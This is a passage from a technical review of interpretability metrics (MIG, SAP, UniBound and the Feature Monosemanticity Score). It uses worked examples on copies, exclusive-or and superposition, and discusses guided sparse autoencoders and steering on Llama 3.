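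SAP can also miss a second unit that encodes the factor nonlinearly. In another of their examples, two units equal the two factors and a third is the sum of their twenty-fifth powers. The third unit depends on both factors, but a linear fit on it explains only about a tenth of the variance of either, so SAP stays high.

### Estimating the information with bins

The advantage of MIG over SAP depends on a good estimate of the mutual information. Chen and colleagues could use the probability distribution that a variational autoencoder supplies for each unit on each input. An ordinary neuron supplies only a single number, so researchers usually bin its activations. As Carbonneau and colleagues describe, a widely used software library then calculates

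*I* = Σ *P*(*i*, *j*) log [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))], summed over all bins *i* of the concept and *j* of the unit,

where each probability is the fraction of inputs that fall in that bin or pair of bins. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used 10,000 inputs and 20 bins, and 20 has become the customary number.

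Binning ignores differences within a bin, and for the fifteenth powers those differences matter a great deal. With 20 bins of equal width, about 86 per cent of the inputs fall in the two middle bins, and the binned estimate of MIG is about 0.37 instead of 1, hardly better than SAP. Bins that each hold the same number of inputs would restore the correct value. With equal-width bins, one extreme activation can also stretch the range so far that nearly all the others share a bin.

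*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) found the same weakness in a controlled test where the relation between units and factors became progressively less linear. Metrics based on binning generally did poorly. A version of MIG that estimates information from the distances between neighbouring data points stayed stable for longer, but it also declined eventually.

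The number of bins also affects the score. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports that a variant of MIG gives low scores when there are few bins, but can still rank models if the number of bins is fixed. MIG values from studies that use different numbers of bins are therefore not directly comparable.

Small samples push the estimate up. With 20 equally filled bins and a yes-or-no concept, a unit unrelated to the concept appears to carry about 19/(2*N* ln 2) bits on average, where *N* is the number of inputs. That is about 0.001 bits for 10,000 inputs but 0.14 bits for 100. In a large layer, the runner-up is the highest of thousands of such estimates, so this error tends to shrink the gap. Locatello and colleagues found that disentanglement scores from 10,000 examples changed little between repeated calculations, while scores from 100 examples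 were considerably less stable.

### Copies, exclusive-or and partial information

Even with perfect estimates, a gap of 0 can have very different causes. If two identical units each determine whether a text is toxic, both carry the full entropy of the concept and the gap is 0, although the network would have scored 1 with only one of them.

At the other extreme, each unit alone may carry no information about the concept. Suppose the concept is "the reply is in a different language from the question", one unit is 1 when the question is in French, and another is 1 when the reply is. All other questions and replies are in English. The concept is the exclusive-or of the two units: it is present when exactly one of them is 1. If questions and replies are each French half the time, independently, then the concept has a 50 per cent chance of being present whatever the value of either unit alone,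 but the two together determine it. Every entry in the concept's column of the matrix is 0. A linear probe on both units can reach at most 75 per cent accuracy, while a nonlinear classifier can reach 100 per cent.

The concept is completely hidden only when the split is even. If 30 per cent of questions and 30 per cent of replies are French, each unit carries about 0.10 bits of the concept's 0.98. The gap between them is still 0 because both carry the same amount.

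Partial information decomposition accounts for both cases. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that two variables carry about a third into four parts. For units *A* and *B* and concept *C*, there is unique information that only *A* carries, unique information that only *B* carries, redundant information that both carry, and synergistic information that is available only from the two together. They combine as follows:

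*I*(*A*; *C*) = redundant + unique to *A*

*I*(*B*; *C*) = redundant + unique to *B*

*I*(*A*, *B*; *C*) = redundant + unique to *A* + unique to *B* + synergistic

Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, applied this to MIG. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

*I*(*A*; *C*) − *I*(*B*; *C*) = unique to *A* − unique to *B*.

The redundant information cancels, so copies score 0. The synergistic information appears only in the third line, which MIG does not use, so exclusive-or also scores 0.

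Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so the decomposition also needs a definition of redundancy. To define it, Williams and Beer find the smaller of the two amounts of information that the units provide about each value of the concept, then average these minimums. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) notes that many people have tried to make the parts precise, and Tokui and Sato report that there is still no agreed definition. The result for the gap holds under all of these definitions.

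The table shows the four parts in bits under Williams and Beer's definition. In the row on three languages, the concept is a text's language, which is equally likely to be English, French or German. Unit *A* fires only on French and unit *B* only on German. The row is one of Williams and Beer's examples with the values renamed.

| Arrangement | Unique to *A* | Unique to *B* | Redundant | Synergistic | Gap |
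|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* carries the concept, *B* is noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect copies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French, rotated by 45° | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three languages | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Both units are noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the three-language case, each unit has unique information, but the amounts are equal and cancel. The rotated row shows why the definition of redundancy is disputed. For every combination of French and dog, exactly one of the two units determines whether the text is French, and the other does not. One could reasonably count this as half a bit of unique information in each unit, with no redundancy or synergy, and the three equations would still hold.

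The problem in the last row also occurs in practice. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, studied a variational autoencoder trained with a setting, β, that pushes the units towards independence. MIG and SAP often rise with β and then collapse. They proved that in a linear model, training with β above 1 drives the units' information about the factors to zero, and both scores fall with it. A low gap can therefore mean that the units carry no information about the factors instead of being entangled. Telling the cases in the table apart requires at least the best unit's own information and the information in all units together.

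Other measures also have trouble detecting joint dependence. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) constructed data in which one factor was a function of two others, so a network could leave it out without losing any information. None of the metrics it examined could distinguish that harmless omission from the loss of an informative factor.

Whether a low score for copies is a fault depends on the purpose of the measurement. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that SAP can be low for a well-separated representation if two units follow the same factor and little else. They suggested grouping correlated units and scoring each group as one. This would raise the score for copies, but it would not help with exclusive-or, because the two units there are independent of each other.

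### The third unit and the rest

MIG compares the best unit only with the second-best. If the best unit carries 0.8 bits about a concept and the next carries 0.3, the difference is 0.5 whether the remaining units carry nothing or thirty of them also carry 0.3. Removing the concept from the network would be a very different task in the two cases.

*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) presents a measure designed for representations with many units. It first divides each unit's information about a factor by the sum over all units. In this example, the best unit's share is 73 per cent if the remaining units carry no information about the factor, and 8 per cent if thirty of them carry 0.3 bits each. But the measure scores units one at a time, so it misses information that several units carry only in combination.

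Tokui and Sato built a case in which such combinations matter. They started with five units that each followed one of five factors almost perfectly, then added five more that each mixed all the factors, plus some noise. When the noise was negligible, the added units together held all the information in the original five. But no single added unit matched any factor well, so the gap fell by only about 10 per cent.

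Their alternative, UniBound, subtracts the information in all the other units together:

[*I*(best unit; *C*) − *I*(all other units; *C*)] / *H*(*C*), or 0 if this is negative,

and averages over the concepts. It is a lower bound on the best unit's unique information under any definition that satisfies the three equations. In the example with ten units it falls to 0.

The two measures also disagreed on trained networks. Tokui and Sato trained several kinds of variational autoencoder with six units on two sets of artificial images. On one set, a type called FactorVAE had a higher MIG than the standard β-VAE but a low UniBound. Pairs of its units shared little information, but the other units together could often reproduce the information the best unit carried.

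UniBound is hard to use on large networks. Binning just five other units jointly, with 20 bins each, requires 3.2 million cells, far more than the usual 10,000 inputs can fill. Tokui and Sato avoided this by using the known distributions of their autoencoders, but ordinary neurons have no such known distributions. Also, in a layer with thousands of neurons, the others together can probably predict most concepts at least as well as any single neuron can, so UniBound would be 0 almost everywhere. The Feature Monosemanticity Score instead removes the best unit and measures how much a classifier's accuracy falls.

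### Units that win for more than one concept

MIG picks the best unit for each concept separately, so the same unit can be the best for several concepts. Suppose one unit is 0 for texts with neither French nor a dog, 1 for French alone, 2 for a dog alone and 3 for both, and a second unit is noise. The first unit alone determines both concepts, so both gaps are 1 and the MIG score is perfect. But that unit is not modular at all, since raising it from 1 to 2 would remove French and add a dog.

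*FAVAE* (2019) found that strong regularisation during training could gather all the factors of a simple dataset in one unit, which made MIG large, and it excluded such cases from its comparison. This was not a problem in Tokui and Sato's autoencoders, where no unit scored highest for more than two factors, and the overall scores were low whenever a unit scored highest for two.

In an example from Locatello and colleagues, completeness and modularity favour different networks. Two autoencoders looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one unit at a time and inspected the images, but the first had a MIG of 0.66 and the second 0.33. The second did better on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score, which measures modularity, with 0.94 against 0.77. Someone choosing by MIG alone would take the network whose units are less specific.

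In *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations*, Li, Murkute and colleagues (2020) proposed a companion measure, MIG-sup, that applies the same subtraction to the rows of the matrix. It first divides every entry by the entropy of its concept. For each unit, it then subtracts the second-largest value from the largest, and averages the results over all units that carry meaningful information. In the four-unit example above, the differences are 0.78, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.62, so MIG-sup is 0.56.

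The unit that encodes both French and dog has a MIG-sup of 0 because it carries all the information about each. Copying a concept across units lowers MIG but not MIG-sup. If two units carry French and a third carries dog, MIG is 0.5 and MIG-sup is 1. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two together, since both reach 1 only when units and concepts correspond one to one.

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) instead changes how each concept's unit is chosen, so that no unit is assigned to two concepts. In the example with the French-and-dog unit and the noise unit, either French or dog would be matched to the noise unit and would score badly.

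Both MIG and MIG-sup are hard to interpret when the concepts are correlated. Suppose two concepts each occur in half of the inputs and agree in 90 per cent of them, and a network has one flawless unit for each. Each unit then carries 0.53 bits about the other concept because of the correlation in the data, so MIG and MIG-sup are both 0.47. Deleting one unit would raise the gap for the remaining unit's concept to 1, although that unit had not changed. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) lists such dependence among the conditions that are especially hard for existing metrics. The artificial image sets used to develop MIG avoid the problem by varying the factors independently, but labelled attributes of real birds or texts rarely vary independently. For such data, a more useful reference point than 1 is the score that flawless units, one for each concept,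 would get on the same inputs.

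## Removing the best unit and adding others: the Feature Monosemanticity Score

The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) combines three measurements for each labelled concept: how accurately the best unit detects it, how much accuracy falls without that unit, and how much it rises when a classifier can apply more tests to the units. Härle and colleagues developed it because a concept can be spread over many units of a language model even if one of them detects it fairly well. They describe the last two measurements as closely related to the mutual information gap.

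### How the score works

FMS uses decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests. Each test compares one unit's activation with a threshold. The first test is the root, and the tree's depth is the largest number of tests it applies to any input.

At each step, the training algorithm picks the unit and threshold that split the inputs into the purest groups, as measured by Gini impurity. For a group in which a fraction *q* of the inputs have the concept, this is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an evenly mixed one. The impurity of a split is the average for its two groups, weighted by their size. Among the four toxicity units scored earlier, the selective unit A has the lowest impurity (0.27), just ahead of the broader unit B (0.29). If each toxic text is counted twice to balance the classes, B has lower impurity than A.

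The calculation for one concept has four steps:

1. Run labelled inputs through the network and record every unit's activations.
2. Train a tree. The unit at the root is the best unit, and the accuracy of the root question alone is the single-unit accuracy, accs₀.
3. Record the accuracy of trees of depth 1, 2, 3 and so on, until it is almost perfect at some depth *n*.
4. Delete the best unit's activations, train a new tree and record the accuracy of its root question. After *p* deletions this accuracy is accsₚ.

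The formulas are then:

local score = 2 × (accs₀ − accsₚ)

global score = 1 − *A*(*n*)/*n*, where *A*(*n*) = Σ (accuracy at depth *i* − accs₀), summed over *i* = 1 to *n*

FMS@*p* = accs₀ × (local score + global score) / 2

With equal numbers of positive and negative inputs, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the factor of 2 makes the local score range from 0 to 1. *A*(*n*)/*n* is the average gain over the single-unit accuracy. For several concepts, FMS is the average of their totals.

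Härle and colleagues give the example of a pretrained sparse autoencoder whose best latent has an accuracy of 0.75. The autoencoder's local score is 0.10 because the next-best latent still reaches 0.70, and its global score is 0.79. The formula gives 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) / 2 = 0.33, but the reported total is 0.34. The difference probably comes from averaging. The accuracy and both scores match this autoencoder's averages across three datasets, and its totals on those datasets (0.37, 0.42 and 0.24) average 0.34.

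### What removal and depth measure

Step 4 retrains the whole tree but records only the accuracy of its root. With one deletion, the local score is therefore twice the difference in accuracy between the best unit and the runner-up. For balanced classes, this is twice the gap that Kumar and colleagues' SAP score measures. Like the mutual information gap, the local score is the same whether one other unit comes close to the best or thirty do.

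Härle and colleagues also describe a version of FMS that uses support vector machines, a type of linear classifier. This version deletes the best unit, then trains a classifier on all the remaining units together. In a layer with thousands of units, that classifier will often match or beat any single unit, which would make the local score zero. The two versions can therefore give very different results for the same network, although Härle and colleagues call the scores directly comparable.

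The global score is harder to interpret because depth is not the number of units. A tree of depth *d* can contain up to 2^*d* − 1 questions, which is 31 at depth 5 and 1,023 at depth 10, and several of these can concern the same unit with different thresholds. An early version of the paper labels the horizontal axis of its accuracy plot "Included features", although the accuracies come from trees of increasing depth. The researchers' published example code also raises the depth by one at a time, and it stops when test accuracy reaches 0.999.

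Oddly, this stopping rule can give a concept that needs two questions the same global score as one that needs hundreds. If accuracy climbs evenly from 0.75 to 1, the average gain is 0.125 and the global score is 0.875, whether the climb takes two depths or forty.

The example code keeps increasing the tree depth until accuracy reaches 0.999 or the depth equals the number of units. Suppose the best unit has an accuracy of 0.70 and deeper trees level off at 0.90. The long plateau dominates the average, so the global score is about 0.80. If accuracy instead climbed evenly to 1, the calculation would stop there with a global score of 0.85. This higher score would make the concept appear less spread out, even though the additional questions raised accuracy more.

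### Ordinary and guided autoencoders

Härle and colleagues used FMS to compare an ordinary sparse autoencoder with their own guided sparse autoencoder (G-SAE), which reserves one latent for each labelled concept. During training, an additional loss, with the same weight as the reconstruction error, pushes that latent towards 1 on tokens (words or parts of words) with the concept and towards 0 on the others. If only the whole text is labelled, every token in it gets that label.

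By itself, the additional loss would essentially turn each reserved latent into a linear probe trained on the language model's activations. A high FMS for such a latent shows that training can put a concept in a chosen position in the autoencoder, not that the language model already had a unit for the concept. *AlignSAE* (2025) uses a similar design, with some latents reserved for labelled relations and another 10,000 or 100,000 latents left free.

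Both autoencoders converted the activations of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, into 24,576 latents, of which 2,048 could be active at once. The researchers took the activations after the model's third or eleventh block and used three datasets:

- RealToxicityPrompts, whose texts have toxicity ratings that the researchers split at 0.5.
- Lines from Shakespeare, paired with modern equivalents.
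- A privacy dataset in which individual words can have one of 24 labels, such as names, phone numbers and addresses.

| Concept | Autoencoder | Single-unit accuracy | Global score | Local score (1 removed) | FMS@1 | FMS@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Toxicity | Guided | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Shakespearean style | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
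| Shakespearean style | Guided | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Privacy, 24 labels | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Privacy, 24 labels | Guided | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Average of the three | Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Average of the three | Guided | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Guidance nearly doubled the average FMS@1. For all 26 concepts, the tree's root was the latent reserved for that concept. The guided latents also separated inputs with and without the concept more clearly. Their average rank-biserial correlation was 0.59 (an AUROC of about 0.80), compared with 0.18 (an AUROC of about 0.59) for the ordinary latents.

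Härle and colleagues report that the ordinary autoencoder needed 41 features on average to match the accuracy of one guided latent. Their figure captions call these nodes, which are questions in the tree, so the number of different latents could be smaller. They also report that some privacy labels, including IP addresses, usernames and telephone numbers, needed more than 750. Three such labels alone would raise the mean over 26 concepts above 86, so the 41 must be another kind of average. It may be the number of nodes at which the ordinary autoencoder's average accuracy reaches that of the guided latents.

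Toxicity improved least. The researchers suggest that it is a more complex concept and might be easier to isolate as separate concepts, such as hate speech and profanity. In their examples, the reserved latent responded throughout toxic texts, while the second-best latent responded only to swear words. A second-best unit can therefore lower the local score without duplicating the best one, because a unit that tracks a narrower concept may predict the broader one quite well.

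Härle and colleagues separately tested a stronger ordinary autoencoder than the one in this comparison. It was a public autoencoder that other researchers had trained, without concept labels, on 8.5 billion tokens of general text. It scored 0.42 on toxicity, compared with 0.37 for G-SAE. The two autoencoders had different training data, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that an autoencoder trained without concept labels can isolate toxicity better than G-SAE did.

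Further training with labels improved this public autoencoder too. Its FMS@1 rose from 0.37 to 0.46 for Shakespearean style, from 0.42 to 0.49 for toxicity and from 0.24 to 0.33 for privacy. On privacy, however, the reconstruction error quadrupled from 0.002 to 0.008, and a score for how well the language model works with the reconstructed activations, where 1 is ideal, fell from 0.991 to 0.897. The researchers describe the autoencoder's general performance after this training as comparable, which fits the results for the other two datasets but not for privacy.

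They also compared G-SAE with the ordinary autoencoder on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, and concluded that the two performed similarly. Two of the metrics they used, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, are weak evidence. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both were too unreliable at their usual settings to evaluate autoencoders.

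### Steering with the latents

Härle and colleagues then tested whether the latents could steer the language model. They scaled a latent's learned direction to the size of the model's activations, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added the result to the activations while the model generated text. The strength is positive to promote the concept and negative to suppress it.

Their success rate averages two scores, one for the intended change and one for the quality of the language. They compared the autoencoders with four other steering methods. Of those four, DiffVec, which derives a steering direction from labelled examples, did best or tied for best on every task.

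| Method | Reducing toxicity | Shakespearean style | Both at once | Protecting privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

G-SAE had the highest success rate on three tasks and tied with DiffVec on the fourth. A language model used as a judge also rated its texts higher in direct comparisons. In other models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 70B, G-SAE reduced measured toxicity by 86 to 93 per cent. Grammar and spelling worsened by about 1 per cent in most of these models but by 12 per cent in Llama 3 70B.

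The ordinary autoencoder's latents had an FMS of only 0.26 to 0.28, yet steering with them achieved between 43 and 87 per cent of G-SAE's improvement over no steering. A latent with a low FMS can therefore still be useful for control. The score measures how well activations predict labels and involves no intervention on the language model.

The researchers note that G-SAE needs labelled data during training, which may be scarce, and that labelling many concepts quickly becomes impractical. In their earlier experiments, weighting the labels more heavily improved interpretability but slightly worsened reconstruction. FMS also needs labels, unlike scores such as the one in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, which rate a latent by the similarity of the inputs that activate it.

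### Testing the formula on simple cases

The invented cases below show what the totals mean. Their values are calculated with the published formula and are not results from Härle and colleagues' experiments. In each case, half of the inputs have the concept, all accuracies are exact, and *p* is 1.

| Arrangement | Single-unit accuracy | Local score | Global score | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect unit, others uninformative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
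| One unit with 80% accuracy, others uninformative | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Two perfect copies | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| French, rotated by 45° | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| All units uninformative | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Exclusive-or, with an ideal tree | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

If no unit carries any information, every accuracy is 0.5. Removing a unit changes nothing, so the local score is 0, but adding questions doesn't help either, so the global score is a perfect 1. The total is 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25. The ordinary autoencoder's score for toxicity was 0.26, although its best latent had an accuracy of 0.69. It scored so close to an uninformative network because its runner-up was just as accurate and because deeper trees did much better.

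Härle and colleagues ran their algorithm with shuffled labels and plotted the accuracies, which stayed near 50 per cent. Those accuracies would give an FMS of about 0.25, so 0.25 is a more useful reference point than 0. Scores can fall below it, as the public autoencoder's did on privacy, where it scored 0.24 even though its average single-unit accuracy was 0.64.

Two perfect copies score 0.50 under FMS@1, which removes only one of them before measuring the drop. A lone unit with an accuracy above 71 per cent scores higher. FMS@2 removes both copies, which raises their score to 1. Under FMS@5, up to five units can share a concept without lowering the local score.

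In the exclusive-or case, neither unit alone does better than guessing, but an ideal tree of depth 2 makes no errors. The gain is 0 at depth 1 and 0.5 at depth 2, an average of 0.25. The global score is therefore 0.75, and the total is 0.5 × 0.75 / 2 = 0.19. A network that fully determines the concept scores lower than one with no information about it.

A real tree would usually not find this solution. At the root, neither of the two relevant units lowers the impurity, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them from thousands of unrelated ones. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) uses exclusive-or to show that no algorithm of this kind can guarantee a good tree for every concept, even though four final groups are enough for exclusive-or. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves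 that such trees also predict exclusive-or poorly when there are many variables. If the tree misses the relevant pair, its accuracy stays near 0.5 and FMS stays near 0.25, the same as if the units contained no information about the concept.

The global score is also never below the single-unit accuracy, accs₀, because no tree can be more than 100 per cent accurate and the average gain is therefore at most 1 − accs₀. In the results above, the global score exceeds accs₀ by only 0.02 to 0.11. Much of G-SAE's higher global score therefore reflects the better accuracy of its best latents, which the formula already counts separately. For balanced classes, these limits put FMS@1 between accs₀²/2 and accs₀². A latent with an accuracy of 0.69 can score anywhere from 0.24 to 0.48, depending on the other units.

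Unbalanced classes raise the minimum score. If one input in ten has the concept, a classifier that always predicts "no" is 90 per cent accurate, so uninformative units score 0.9 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.45. A perfect unit scores only 0.60 in total, because accuracy cannot fall below 0.9 when the unit is removed, which limits its local score to 0.2. Scores are comparable only if researchers balance the classes or use balanced accuracy.

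Replacing the average of the local and global scores with their harmonic mean would remove the floor of 0.25, because the harmonic mean is close to zero if either score is. When Härle and colleagues tried this, the ordinary autoencoder's toxicity score fell from 0.26 to 0.01. They kept the average because they regard the two scores as complementary and because the harmonic mean is very sensitive to small fluctuations near zero. The harmonic mean would also give two perfect copies a score of 0, the same as units with no information about the concept.

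An independent test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) supports caution about the totals. Klotz and colleagues calculated FMS for trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations, using representations from the image network CLIP. The scores differed little between the three on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, but did distinguish them on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The floor leaves less room for differences, but it doesn't explain why the two datasets gave different results. They also averaged the score to judge whole autoencoders, which they acknowledge was not its original purpose.

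Other evaluations have similar trouble with random baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept either the directions of the latents or their activation patterns at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.69 on a test of how well a few latents can predict concepts, while fully trained ones scored 0.72.

No single way of combining single-unit accuracy, the local score and the global score can distinguish all of these cases, so researchers should report the three separately, along with the class balance, the number of removed units and the stopping rule. An accuracy of 1 with a local score of 0 then points to a second unit that is just as good. An accuracy near 0.5 means that no single unit detects the concept well, but testing whether units determine it jointly requires a classifier that can combine them.

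### Other concepts on the same unit

Even a perfect FMS for "dog" does not show that the unit responds only to that concept. The calculation uses only the dog labels, so it cannot detect whether the unit also responds to French.

One unit from the previous section is 0 for texts with neither property, 1 for French alone, 2 for a dog alone and 3 for both. A threshold of 1.5 on this unit detects dogs perfectly, so deeper trees cannot improve the accuracy. If all other units are noise, removing this one lowers the accuracy to 0.5. FMS for dog is therefore 1, even though the unit's value also shows whether the text is in French.

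FMS is lower for French because no single threshold separates 1 and 3 from 0 and 2, which limits the single-unit accuracy to 0.75. The tree needs two more levels to classify French perfectly, and it can do this by splitting on the same unit again. Assuming equally frequent combinations, the local score is 0.50, the global score is 0.92 and the total is 0.53. The global score falls below 1 even though other units don't improve the classifier.

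*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats non-redundancy (one unit per concept) and monosemanticity (one concept per unit) as separate requirements. Despite its name, FMS mainly tests non-redundancy, together with accuracy. In the terms used earlier, it measures completeness rather than modularity.

To test modularity, researchers have to score the same unit against other labels. Härle and colleagues did some of this outside FMS by plotting each privacy latent's average activation for every privacy label. The guided latents responded mainly to their own labels and not to unlabelled words, but some responded weakly to related labels, as with given names and last names. In one example, the ordinary autoencoder's latents for usernames and email addresses tended to activate together, while the guided username latent activated without the email latent. This is evidence that the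 guided latents are fairly modular across the labelled privacy concepts, but it cannot rule out responses to concepts the dataset does not label.

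## What superposition does to the scores

The mutual information gap (MIG) and Härle and colleagues' Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) compare single units, but superposition depends on the angles between feature directions. The worked cases below show that these scores are only loosely related to superposition. The networks are hypothetical, and the values come from the published formulas, not from experiments. In every case, the target concept is present in half of the inputs, and the data are unlimited, so no unit scores well by chance. Linear probe accuracy is included for comparison.

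### A rotation without superposition

Take two units and two independent concepts, French (*F*) and dog (*D*), each present in half of the texts. Turning their directions by an angle θ gives

first unit = *F* cos θ − *D* sin θ

second unit = *F* sin θ + *D* cos θ.

The two directions stay perpendicular, so this network is never in superposition, and a linear probe always recovers *F* exactly. The scores for French nevertheless change:

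| Angle | Best unit's accuracy | Runner-up's accuracy | MIG | FMS@1 | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Between 0° and 45° | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 45° | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.33 | 100% |

In the middle row, at 10°, the second unit is 0 for texts with neither property, 0.17 for French alone, 0.98 for a dog alone and 1.16 for both. No single threshold separates French from the rest, but all four values differ, so you can tell from the exact value whether the text is French. The same is true of the first unit, so the gap is 0. Without noise, even the slightest turn lowers MIG from 1 to 0.

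In practice the drop depends on the estimator. With 20 bins of equal width, the second unit's values for "neither" and "French alone" share a bin until the angle reaches about three degrees, so the estimated gap stays at 1 until then and falls to 0 afterward. Noise in the activations would make the decline gradual.

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The features can be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons, the network can represent features nonlinearly, or its representations can combine parts without having separate features at all.

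### Three features in two neurons

In the next example, the concepts French, dog and toxic have directions 120° apart in the activation space of two neurons, with French along the first neuron's axis. Exactly one concept is active on each input. The target concept is active on half of the inputs and each of the others on a quarter.

If French is the target, the first neuron is 1 on French inputs and −0.5 on all others, so it detects French perfectly. The second neuron is 0 on French inputs, 0.87 on dog inputs and −0.87 on toxic inputs. Its exact value is also enough to identify French, which makes the gap 0. But because 0 lies between the other two values, a single threshold on this neuron gets only 75 per cent right. The local score is 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5, the global score is 1, and FMS@1 is 0.75.

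If dog is the target, the second neuron detects it perfectly. The first neuron has the same value, −0.5, for dog and toxic inputs, so it gives only 0.31 bits of information about dog. The gap is 0.69, while FMS@1 is again 0.75. By symmetry, the results for toxic are the same.

MIG therefore ranks French far below the other two concepts, although all three stand in exactly the same relation to one another. The difference comes only from where the neuron axes happen to lie. Two small changes to the example show how much the scores depend on such details:

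| Version | MIG: French | MIG: dog | MIG: toxic | FMS@1: French | FMS@1: dog | FMS@1: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All directions turned by 10° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A third of the negative examples have no active feature | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

After the 10° turn, each neuron has three different values for the three features, so each neuron determines the active feature and every gap vanishes. Dog inputs have the lowest value on one neuron and the highest on the other, so both neurons detect dog perfectly and it gets the same FMS@1 as two exact copies. Blank inputs increase French's gap because they put a 0 on the second neuron, just as French inputs do, so that neuron no longer determines whether the text is French.

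In every row, the angles between the features are 120° and a linear probe is 100 per cent accurate. The amount of superposition is the same throughout, but MIG ranges from 0 to 0.69 and FMS@1 from 0.50 to 0.83.

The probe becomes less accurate only when features occur together. If each of the three features is independently present in half of the inputs, no decoder can exceed 87.5 per cent accuracy on any of them, because inputs with all three look the same as inputs with none. MIG is 0.75 for French and 0.25 for the other two, so French now has the highest gap instead of the lowest, even though the network has lost information about it.

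### Random directions in 512 neurons

Real layers have far more neurons, and a concept's direction usually has some component along each of them. The simplest model of this situation makes five assumptions:

- The layer has *d* neurons and many more features than neurons.
- Each feature has a random direction of length one, and an active feature has the value 1.
- The target is present in half of the inputs, independently of everything else.
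- On average, *K* of the other features are active, each of them rarely and independently.
- The sum of their contributions is approximately normally distributed.

A random direction of length one has a component of about *z*/√*d* along any given neuron, where *z* is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The target's presence therefore shifts the neuron's activation by *z*/√*d*. Each other active feature adds a random amount with a typical size of 1/√*d*, and *K* of them together produce interference with a standard deviation of √(*K*/*d*). Dividing the shift by the interference gives the neuron's signal-to-noise ratio:

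|*z*|/√*K*.

The number of neurons has cancelled out. A wider layer helps the best neuron only by offering more draws of *z*.

A linear readout along the target's own direction has a signal of 1. The interference again has a standard deviation of √(*K*/*d*), because two random directions overlap by about 1/√*d*. Its signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

√(*d*/*K*).

With a threshold halfway between the two means, the accuracy is Φ(ratio/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

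For *d* = 512 and *K* = 10, the largest |*z*| among the neurons averages 3.25, which gives a ratio of 1.03 and an accuracy of about 70 per cent. The second-largest averages 2.96, which gives a ratio of 0.94 and an accuracy of about 68 per cent. A typical neuron, with |*z*| at its median of 0.67, has an accuracy of only 54 per cent. The linear readout has a ratio of 7.2 and an accuracy above 99.9 per cent.

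The local score is about 0.03. Removing five neurons instead of one raises it only to about 0.08. The best neuron carries 0.17 bits about the target and the second-best 0.14, so MIG is also about 0.03. The global score depends on the accuracy of deep trees, which has no simple formula, but the score must lie between the single-unit accuracy and 1. FMS@1 is therefore between 0.25 and 0.36, whereas a layer with no information about the concept scores 0.25.

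| Neurons (*d*) | Other active features (*K*) | Best neuron | Runner-up | Local score | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5 | 77% | 75% | 0.04 | over 99.9% |
| 512 | 10 | 70% | 68% | 0.03 | over 99.9% |
| 512 | 50 | 59% | 58% | 0.02 | 94.5% |
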